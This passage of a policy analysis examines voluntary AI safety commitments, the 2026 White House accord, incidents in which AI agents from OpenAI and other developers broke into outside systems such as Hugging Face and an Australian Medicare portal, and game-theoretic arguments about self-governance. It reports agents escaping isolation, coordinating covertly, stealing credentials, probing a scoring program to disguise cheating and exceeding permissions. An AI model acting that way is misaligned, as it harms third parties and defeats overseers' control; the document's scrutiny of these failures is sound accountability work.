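Companies scored highest on the promise to identify AI-made sound and images, averaging 92 percent. This average is inflated because half of them made no models that produce either, so they met the promise without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

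### Why a zero may not be a breach

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no company document adequately showing that the company kept the promise. The company may have broken the promise or kept it without saying so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so publishing nothing about the other seven is not itself a breach.

The innocent explanation is more plausible for some promises than for others. A company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights, since the description might help a thief. The commitment to protect weights also made little sense for some signatories, because several mostly did not develop models and Meta was then letting anyone download the weights of its main models. There is some evidence that companies were doing more than they published. In 2024, MIT Technology Review sent questions to the seven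 original signatories, and six answered. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, the magazine found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats. However, the companies were reporting on themselves, and their answers did not cover the nine later signatories, most of which scored worse.

Rewards for reporting flaws work only if people know about them, so a lack of public evidence is much harder to excuse here. Eight companies show no sign of offering such rewards, and they probably had no scheme that covered their AI models.

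Public reporting is the one area where a company's silence counts against it. OpenAI had the highest overall score but missed the indicators for reporting its flagship model's limitations and suitable uses. On the study's evidence, these are clearer failures to keep a promise than most of the zero scores for weight security.

The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their pledges. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the pledge. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-run consortium, but the study found no clear sign that members shared information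 about risks there. OpenAI's score of 83 percent and Apple's of 13 percent therefore don't measure the share of promises each company kept.

 The score measures how much of its conduct each company had documented in public.

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from this. Commitments should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They should fit the company, so that a firm that trains no models does not promise to guard model weights. The public should also be able to check them, for example through a report six months after signing on what the company has done about each promise and whether it changed anything as a result. The 2026 accord does reasonably well on the second point, since it addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, but badly on the third.

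The 2023 pledges also weakened when the Biden administration, which had asked for them, left office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order but did not cancel the pledges, which were the companies' own commitments. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their pledges, and only some explicitly said they would. Inflection said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

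### After Seoul

The central promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework, and anyone can check whether a company did. Several signatories met the Paris deadline, but others did not. xAI had only a draft ready in February 2025 and published a finished version that August. The low scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the promise to publish with a document that committed it to little.

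Google's safety reporting has also been disputed. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first report on the model's safety some weeks later. In an open letter in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and the commitments did not provide for anyone to settle such disputes.

Companies have kept their promise to stop less well than their promise to publish. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment and Meta's softer rule for high-risk models are both hard to reconcile with the promise to stop. Neither is a clear breach, because the Seoul text lets each company choose the thresholds that trigger the promise, so a company can change what it has promised governments by revising its thresholds.

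### The dates set on 3 December 2026

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. By mid-October the task force was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, and the White House announced dates.

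The verbs in the White House statement vary. CNA quotes most of it, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes one passage at greater length.

| Date | Step | The White House's verb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls on models | "agreed" |
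| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord | "will aim to" |

The wording is weakest for the only step at which anyone reviews whether the company has complied. Companies may have wanted leeway because appointing independent directors takes time, but with this wording, a company whose committee has not met by the end of January would not have broken its pledge.

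The firmer promises are also easier to keep than they sound. The minimum standards are internal, and the quoted passages don't say what they must contain, so an undemanding standard would satisfy the pledge. The December roadmap is a schedule for introducing controls, which a company can publish without having the controls in place. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing an audit.

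Still, the deadlines are an improvement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. In January 2027 a journalist will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The 2023 signatories never faced questions like these tied to a deadline.

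### The case for the accord, and what its predecessor was for

Trump's main argument is that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse the models. His administration also argues that regulation would help China overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress had not acted because technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force and consensus was elusive.

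David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility and submitting to external audits, and called this "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". Sanger thinks Sacks is right about how long such an agreement would take.

The officials have a point about speed, since six companies accepted outside audits and board oversight in a single afternoon, while Congress had passed nothing. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. That is a better argument than Trump's about complexity, but a statute could impose that duty too. Sacks compares the accord with a treaty, though the obvious alternative is an American law. Trump's point about complexity seems at odds with the accord's third layer, which depends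 on outsiders being able to examine the controls on these models.

Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge, sees the accord as a return to a stage the government had already left. "We recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough," he told Sanger, adding that this was why Biden followed them with an executive order. He thinks AI's rapid progress gives the government even more reason to act now. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic and other companies, and as a former official he has an interest in presenting his own work as the first part of a larger plan.

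The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called AI companies' voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that managing the risks would require new laws and enforcement. In TechRadar's *AI companies voluntarily commit to better safety and transparency*, an unnamed source said that legislation would be "critical" and that executive action was on its way. Three months later, President Biden's executive order made the promise to share safety information with the government partly compulsory while it was in force.

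The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mark Zuckerberg described the accord to reporters as a start. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

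## What companies did when their controls failed in 2026

In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that their models would not hack into systems in unintended ways, but some of their models had already done so. Earlier that year, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing or training had accessed external computer systems without authorisation, and Meta had reported a smaller incident. No federal law specified whom the companies had to inform, how quickly, or whether they had to stop work, so their responses are a good test of self-governance.

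Several of the incidents began as tests of how well a model could hack. In such tests, the company switches off the safeguards it uses in its public products so that the model can try, and relies on isolating the model from the internet. If the isolation fails, little else prevents the model from hacking other people's computers.

### When each side found out

All dates in this table are in 2026, and a dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

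| Case | Date of the event | Company learned of it | Company told the affected party | Public disclosure | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
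| Three companies (Google) | May | – | – | By late September | – |
| Smaller incident (Meta) | – | – | – | By early September | Meta |

Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The public may have learned of the earliest breach three months or more after it happened. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

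The Google case is the least certain. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents would predate it. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* mentions Meta's incident only in passing and describes it and Anthropic's as smaller than OpenAI's.

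The two OpenAI cases have enough confirmed dates to measure the delays.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| End of the breach to OpenAI's discovery | 7 days | Up to 54 days |
| Discovery to telling the affected party | Same day | At least 29 days |
| End of the breach to telling the affected party | 7 days | 83 days |
| End of the breach to first public disclosure | 3 days | At least 96 days |

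### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach began in a test in which OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents try to solve hacking problems, many of which could not be solved in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

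OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and told the software's developer. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

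The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance of the message board, although colleagues had seen signs of one in May. OpenAI's first failure was that what one team knew did not reach the people deciding whether to restart.

OpenAI also failed to recognise the attack as its own agents' work after it became public. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led investigators to credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week.

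OpenAI acted quickly once it connected the attack to its agents. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. But Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had done much of their work within 13 hours. OpenAI's notice came a week later, so it could help Hugging Face understand the attack but not stop it.

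OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. The technical report concedes early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The admission counts in OpenAI's favour, because without it outsiders could hardly have learned what its staff saw in May and June.

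OpenAI still chose what to leave out of its report. Forlini notes that the report omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents and contains less technical evidence than the one Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier. OpenAI also withholds the name of another organisation whose service the agents used to store stolen material. It may have good reason to protect that organisation, but no outside authority decided whether the public should know its name.

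### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case reflects worse on OpenAI because the company waited at least four weeks after it knew. The best account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, local time, and retrieved data, some of it non-public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

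The email described a "security vulnerability" and said an OpenAI model had used it to read program files. Staff found the email a day and a half later, in a routine check of the inbox, and initially rated the incident low-impact. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable and said the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

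OpenAI said it had spent the time between August and September investigating and validating the facts. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the situation was novel and that the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. He apologised and called the response "not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

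The novelty argument is weak. Three weeks before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, it had contacted Hugging Face within hours, while its own evidence was still preliminary. A better defence is that OpenAI was sorting through many possible incidents at once, and that a two-month-old intrusion looked less urgent than stolen credentials that might still work. Neither point explains why it wrote to a public inbox, especially when the breach affected a national government.

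But OpenAI is not responsible for the whole delay. Albanese's office did not hear of the breach until 19 September, nine days after the email. The day before, Services Australia's chief information security officer had written that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Albanese then made the announcement himself, less than two weeks before the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The government thus had its own reasons to control when the public found out.

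At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. This is good evidence that companies can report their failures without a law requiring it. But OpenAI found the breach in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had noticed and announced first. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, OpenAI might have had no reason to conduct the review.

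### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two nonprofits to study the Hugging Face breach. METR tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research works on keeping AI systems under control. The three organizations agreed on terms on 29 July. Three researchers worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days; OpenAI had planned for two but invited them back twice. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff members and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

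According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to find or steal the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce them. The agents' written reasoning indicates that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI partly accepts this in its accompanying post, but the technical report makes the agents' behaviour look more like ordinary cheating than it was.

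The terms kept the investigators from examining OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and the agents' later spread through OpenAI's systems. The agreement also excluded the questions of how well safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mark. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

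They also could not run that model themselves, and three people could not read all the material. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They caught it making errors and say it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

The investigation therefore provides useful evidence about the agents but little about the company. The public's information about the decision on 27 June to let the run continue comes from OpenAI. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying". A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blames OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wants investigators to have access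 like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and wants the law to require it if necessary.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) calls OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent. That praise is reasonable because OpenAI allowed more access than any federal law required, but criticism is also reasonable because OpenAI did not let its own decisions be investigated. METR has since asked for more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

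### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI also slowed its own work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach and its finding about Astra's hacking ability as reasons, and said the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

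eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that the pause was narrower than the word implies. Smaller training runs went ahead, partly to check whether the new safeguards worked. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that the largest run was still on hold. It restarted the run two days later, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began giving customers access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them.

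Anthropic took similar steps. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its safety framework no longer required it to pause, so these steps were voluntary and Anthropic could decide when to resume.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models worked with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which again left the decision to the company.

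The most expensive decision may have been to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over its own test results when it had strong commercial reasons to release one. However, OpenAI can still release the model whenever it decides that it is safe enough.

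These measures fit Karnofsky's expectation that companies would not pause for long because of a written policy. The companies did stop some work without a law requiring it, mostly for weeks and after a failure had shown that their controls were inadequate. They also had a self-interested reason to stop, since a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's systems risks lawsuits, criminal inquiries and losing customers.

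### Whether the corrections worked

OpenAI changed its procedures while work was on hold. Before July, it monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not of the agents in the Hugging Face test. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

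OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying what the agents had done, so a new kind of failure could be harder to catch.

The September incident suggests that OpenAI's reporting had improved more than its containment. An agent again got past its restrictions, so containment was still inadequate a month after the company had described its improvements. But OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within about five days, compared with the weeks or months it had taken over the Medicare breach.

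OpenAI also built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards on its public version, did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

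A British government test supported the warning. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with its filters against hacking switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reason for outsiders not to rely on a developer's own test to decide whether it has fixed a problem, although the result does not prove OpenAI's was false, because the two tests differ.

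### What outsiders still had to take on trust

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age, but the public knows the names of only some of those organisations. The company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review and using about 7,000 specialised chips. Kwon told the October inquiry that the company was reviewing tests dating back to November 2025. An outside body could not easily repeat work on this scale, even with access to the records.

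In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set itself deadlines for disclosing future ones. According to news coverage quoted in an Australian official's email, OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that needed a minor investigation within 12. These deadlines would have been a clear improvement on the Medicare case, although OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

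Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites. That may well be true, but the inquiry had only Anthropic's own search to rely on. METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Nobody outside the companies can say what share of all such incidents these are.

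Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, called the Hugging Face breach unprecedented but told The Indian Express that he could not know for sure, because companies still report such incidents voluntarily. California's reporting rule is a partial exception. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting in Australia.

The companies caught, reported and corrected serious failures without a federal law, and OpenAI published facts that embarrassed it. They were less dependable when only they knew that something had gone wrong. OpenAI told Hugging Face immediately about a breach that was already public, but took at least four weeks to tell Australia about one that nobody else had noticed. Two cases from one company cannot establish a pattern, and Anthropic's decision to publish its own incidents is evidence against one.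 But outsiders depend most on a company's willingness to report when an incident is hidden, and this record would omit any that a company decided not to disclose.

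## Can voluntary commitments do the work of law?

A law on frontier AI is supposed to make companies take precautions even when these cost them money and nobody is watching. It is much less obvious that a voluntary commitment can do that. People can still defend self-governance without claiming that companies behave perfectly, because legislators and agencies also make mistakes, and a bad law can be harder to correct than a bad company policy.

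### The defence of self-governance

The most obvious advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between February and July 2026, a pace that Congress could hardly match. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives an example of how quickly a rule can go out of date. After lawmakers set thresholds based on training compute, developers began to release reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Ball says many existing thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier.

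The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of this kind, so the warning is relevant. But Ball proposes regulating the companies at the frontier, whatever models they build, and a statute could do that. His example is a better argument against such thresholds than against laws in general. Quick revision also has a drawback, since Zhu found that most material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

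Companies also know more about their models than officials do. Ball expects a regulator in such a technical field to defer to the firms it oversees. He adds that agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress underfunds even the ones it supports. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. The agency was short of money and used outdated computer systems, even though the controls often had bipartisan support.

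Ball also worries that a single AI regulator would attract lobbying from everybody whose work AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors or teachers might press it to require that a licensed professional review whatever an AI system produces in their field. This is a serious objection to an agency with power over AI in general, but a much weaker one to a narrow law on weapons and hacking, because these groups would have little to ask for under such a law.

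Self-governance also lets companies experiment, which was part of Karnofsky's hope for safety frameworks. If a legislature had set the frameworks' contents in 2023, it would probably have gotten some of them wrong.

Defenders also argue that public commitments may be enforceable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the White House accord of September 2026 as self-regulation with a means of enforcement, because the Federal Trade Commission may be able to act against a company that breaks a public commitment. Cato approves of letting companies choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It also expects audits to find flaws before they cause harm and to help courts tell a reckless company from an unlucky one.

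Cato goes too far when it says that auditing will assure the public that companies meet "the highest standards of care". The accord sets no standard of care and does not require companies to publish the audits. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended, even if the company designed them to do very little. Cato also relies on a federal agency using a statute to enforce the accord, so to that extent the accord depends on the law.

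### Ball's market in private regulators

Ball does not propose to rely on pledges either. He wants a legislature to create competing private regulators, which developers could choose to join. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer that opts in chooses one of these bodies, which sets safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
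3. In return, the developer receives a safe harbour. Nobody can sue it in tort, the law of civil wrongs, over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it fails to comply with the standards, or if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can withdraw a licence from one that neglects its work.

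One danger is that developers will all pick the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that when a private body loses its licence, every developer it certified loses its protection. If two companies use the same lax body and one causes a disaster, the other loses its protection too, so both have a reason to choose a stricter body. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. A commission might well hesitate to strip several large companies of protection for what one of them did, and the companies could count on that hesitation.

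A more basic difficulty is that Ball's voluntary scheme depends on the threat of legal liability. The safe harbour is worth having only if courts might otherwise hold developers liable for their customers' misdeeds. Ball thinks developers should not be liable, just as a telephone company is not liable when somebody uses its lines for fraud. If judges came to agree with him, developers would already have the protection and would gain little by opting in.

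The safe harbour also does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball imagined an OpenAI model that escaped from a test and defrauded people on the internet, and he thought OpenAI should probably be liable. He wrote this in April 2025, fifteen months before the Hugging Face breach. Certification under his scheme would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over that breach.

### The competition objection as a game

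The main objection to voluntary commitments is that a company cannot sustain an expensive promise while its rivals race ahead. A simple game with two companies makes the argument precise. Each company chooses either to race or to show restraint, which means taking expensive precautions and releasing models later. The illustrative payoffs below include whatever the companies care about, such as profit and reputation, but leave out harm to the public.

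| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 4 to the racer, 0 to the other | 3 to the racer, 0 to the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival shows restraint gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. Promising restraint beforehand makes no difference, because there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

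Now suppose a company that races pays a penalty *F* with probability *p*, for an average penalty of *pF*. Against a restrained rival, racing now yields 4 − *pF* and restraint yields 3. Against a racing rival, racing yields 1 − *pF* and restraint yields 0. Restraint is the better choice in both cases once *pF* exceeds 1.

If the authorities catch a quarter of all breaches (*p* = 0.25), the penalty *F* has to exceed 4, which is everything a company gains by racing alone. If they catch half, it has to exceed 2, and if they catch one in twenty, it has to exceed 20. A legislature can thus get the same effect from better inspection or heavier penalties, but a law with little inspection needs very large penalties.

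A public pledge can change a company's behaviour if the penalty for breaking it is serious enough and outsiders are likely enough to notice. The penalty can be lost customers, angry employees or an FTC case, as well as a fine. Detection is the harder condition to meet, since public anger does not deter a company that expects to keep its failures secret.

A reward can have the same effect as a penalty. If certification under Ball's scheme were worth more than 1 to a company that restrains itself, and nothing to one that races, restraint would again be the better choice.

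Companies may also restrain themselves without any outside penalty if they play the same game repeatedly. A company that races today gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If its rival responds by racing in every later round, the company gets 1 instead of 3 in each of those rounds, a loss of 2. When each round matters more than a third as much to the company as the one before it, the later losses outweigh the gain. This is probably the best theoretical case for self-governance among a few large companies that expect to compete for decades. It fails if a company can race in secret, or if it believes the next model could decide the competition permanently.

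The assurance game changes only two payoffs. Mutual restraint now gives each company 4, and racing alone gives 3. A company might have these preferences if it feared that a disaster would ruin the whole industry and wanted to be careful, but not alone.

Suppose a company thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *q*. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4*q*, and racing has an expected payoff of 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Restraint is the better choice when *q* exceeds 0.5, so a credible pledge from each company can be enough without the threat of a penalty.

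However, it is hard to make the pledge credible. Even a company that plans to race would gladly sign, because it gets 3 instead of 1 if its rival holds back. The rival therefore learns very little from a signature alone, and each company needs some way to see what the other is doing. An outside auditor would be useful here even without the power to punish anyone.

Trust is also harder when there are more companies. Suppose a company wants to restrain itself only if all five of its rivals do, and the rivals decide independently. If it thinks each rival is 80 percent likely to restrain itself, the chance that all five will is only about 33 percent. For that chance to reach 50 percent, the company would have to think each rival was about 87 percent likely to do so.

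### Which game fits the companies

This probably depends on what the company has promised. Some precautions are cheap, such as paying outsiders to report flaws, and others protect the company itself, such as guarding its valuable model weights against theft. A sensible company might take these precautions whatever its rivals did, so neither game applies. However, a company that pauses training alone for a long time could lose customers, staff and investors to the companies that carry on.

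Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment resembled the prisoner's dilemma, but its newer promise to match its competitors if all of them are careful is what a company in the assurance game would offer. It is hard to know how much weight to give such statements, because every company has a reason to say that it would gladly show restraint if the others did. Saying so makes it look responsible and leaves the blame with its competitors.

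Conduct is better evidence, though it does not settle the matter either. OpenAI slowed its own work in 2026 without a promise from its rivals to do the same, but its agents' break-ins had by then made racing riskier for the company, which in effect imposed a penalty. The slowdown may therefore be consistent with the prisoner's dilemma. On this reading, OpenAI held back because *pF* had gone up, and its restraint may not last once people stop paying attention.

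Companies' incentive to keep their pledges may also weaken over time. If a company comes to believe that the first developer to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently, it will see much more value in racing while others hold back and much less in future cooperation. Pledges would then be weakest when the models were most dangerous. Companies' public statements are a poor guide to whether they believe this.

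### Companies that do not sign, and the limits of antitrust law

A pledge does not bind companies that stay out of it, as Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir did in September 2026. The Cato Institute likes the accord but asks what would happen if a new frontier developer ignored it. Courts might eventually treat the accord as industry custom and judge everyone by it, but Cato concedes that this would take time. It also points out that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them.

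In the prisoner's dilemma, a signatory that holds back while an outsider races gets nothing for its restraint. A statute handles newcomers better because it covers them as soon as they meet its definition. But a statute also has gaps, most obviously developers abroad that do no business in the United States. The model also shows why partial coverage is so unpopular with the companies it covers. If a penalty applies to only one of the two companies, that company holds back and gets 0 while its rival gets 4.

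Companies might try to solve the problem among themselves by agreeing to restrain themselves and punishing whoever cheats. Both steps are risky because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new products could look like one. Ball warns that developers risk an investigation even by sharing safety research directly, which is one reason he wants a neutral body to act as an intermediary. He notes that the Frontier Model Forum already does some of this.

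Punishment is harder still, because antitrust rules often restrict the explicit penalties that members of an industry can impose on each other, as King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. AI companies can therefore compare test methods through a forum fairly safely, but they would take a legal risk by agreeing to fine any company among them that released a model too soon.

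There is a good reason for these limits. Companies may gain a lot from mutual restraint partly because it leaves their customers with fewer choices and higher prices. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but that would again require a law, and an official to check that the agreements were really about safety.

### People outside the companies have no say

Even if every company kept every promise, outsiders would still have had no part in deciding what the promises should be. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) turns this complaint into a test by rating six arrangements for governing AI against six requirements from political theory, on a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. The arrangements include the EU's AI Act and the regulation of medical devices by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

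The voluntary commitments of frontier developers come out worst. Rost rates them as failing on four of the six requirements:

- **Legitimacy.** Those whom a decision binds should be able to accept the reasons for it. The companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results, and no legislature authorised them to do so.
- **Accountability.** Some body should be able to find out what a company did, make it explain itself and impose consequences.
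- **Non-domination.** Nobody should have unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. People who might suffer from a release have no way to challenge it.
- **Resilience.** The arrangement should survive the failure of one part. If a company's own safety staff leave or fail, nobody outside takes over their work.

He rates the commitments as strained on the other two requirements, which concern the power to correct or stop a system and whether decisions happen at the right level. He rates the FDA as strained on only one requirement and strong on accountability, because it can recall a device or withdraw permission to sell it.

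Rost's ratings need some caution, partly because he devised the framework and did all the scoring himself. He acknowledges that another analyst might differ on borderline cases, and that he cannot use his sample to separate the effect of very capable AI from that of weak institutions. He also overstates the lack of accountability, given the FTC's powers and California's law. One of his criteria is democratic authorisation, which a purely voluntary commitment fails almost by definition, so that part of the result restates the objection more than it supports it.

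Defenders of voluntary commitments could reply that elected presidents asked for the pledges of 2023 and 2026, and that people do not vote on most products. The second point is fair for ordinary products, because anyone who dislikes one can refuse to buy it. But a bystander such as Hugging Face could not have protected itself by buying from another company.

A law would not automatically solve the problem. Rost finds that the EU's AI Act has difficulty meeting the standards of both legitimacy and non-domination, partly because technical committees decide what its general terms mean in practice. But citizens can vote out the people who pass a law and challenge officials in court, and they have neither recourse against a company's safety policy.

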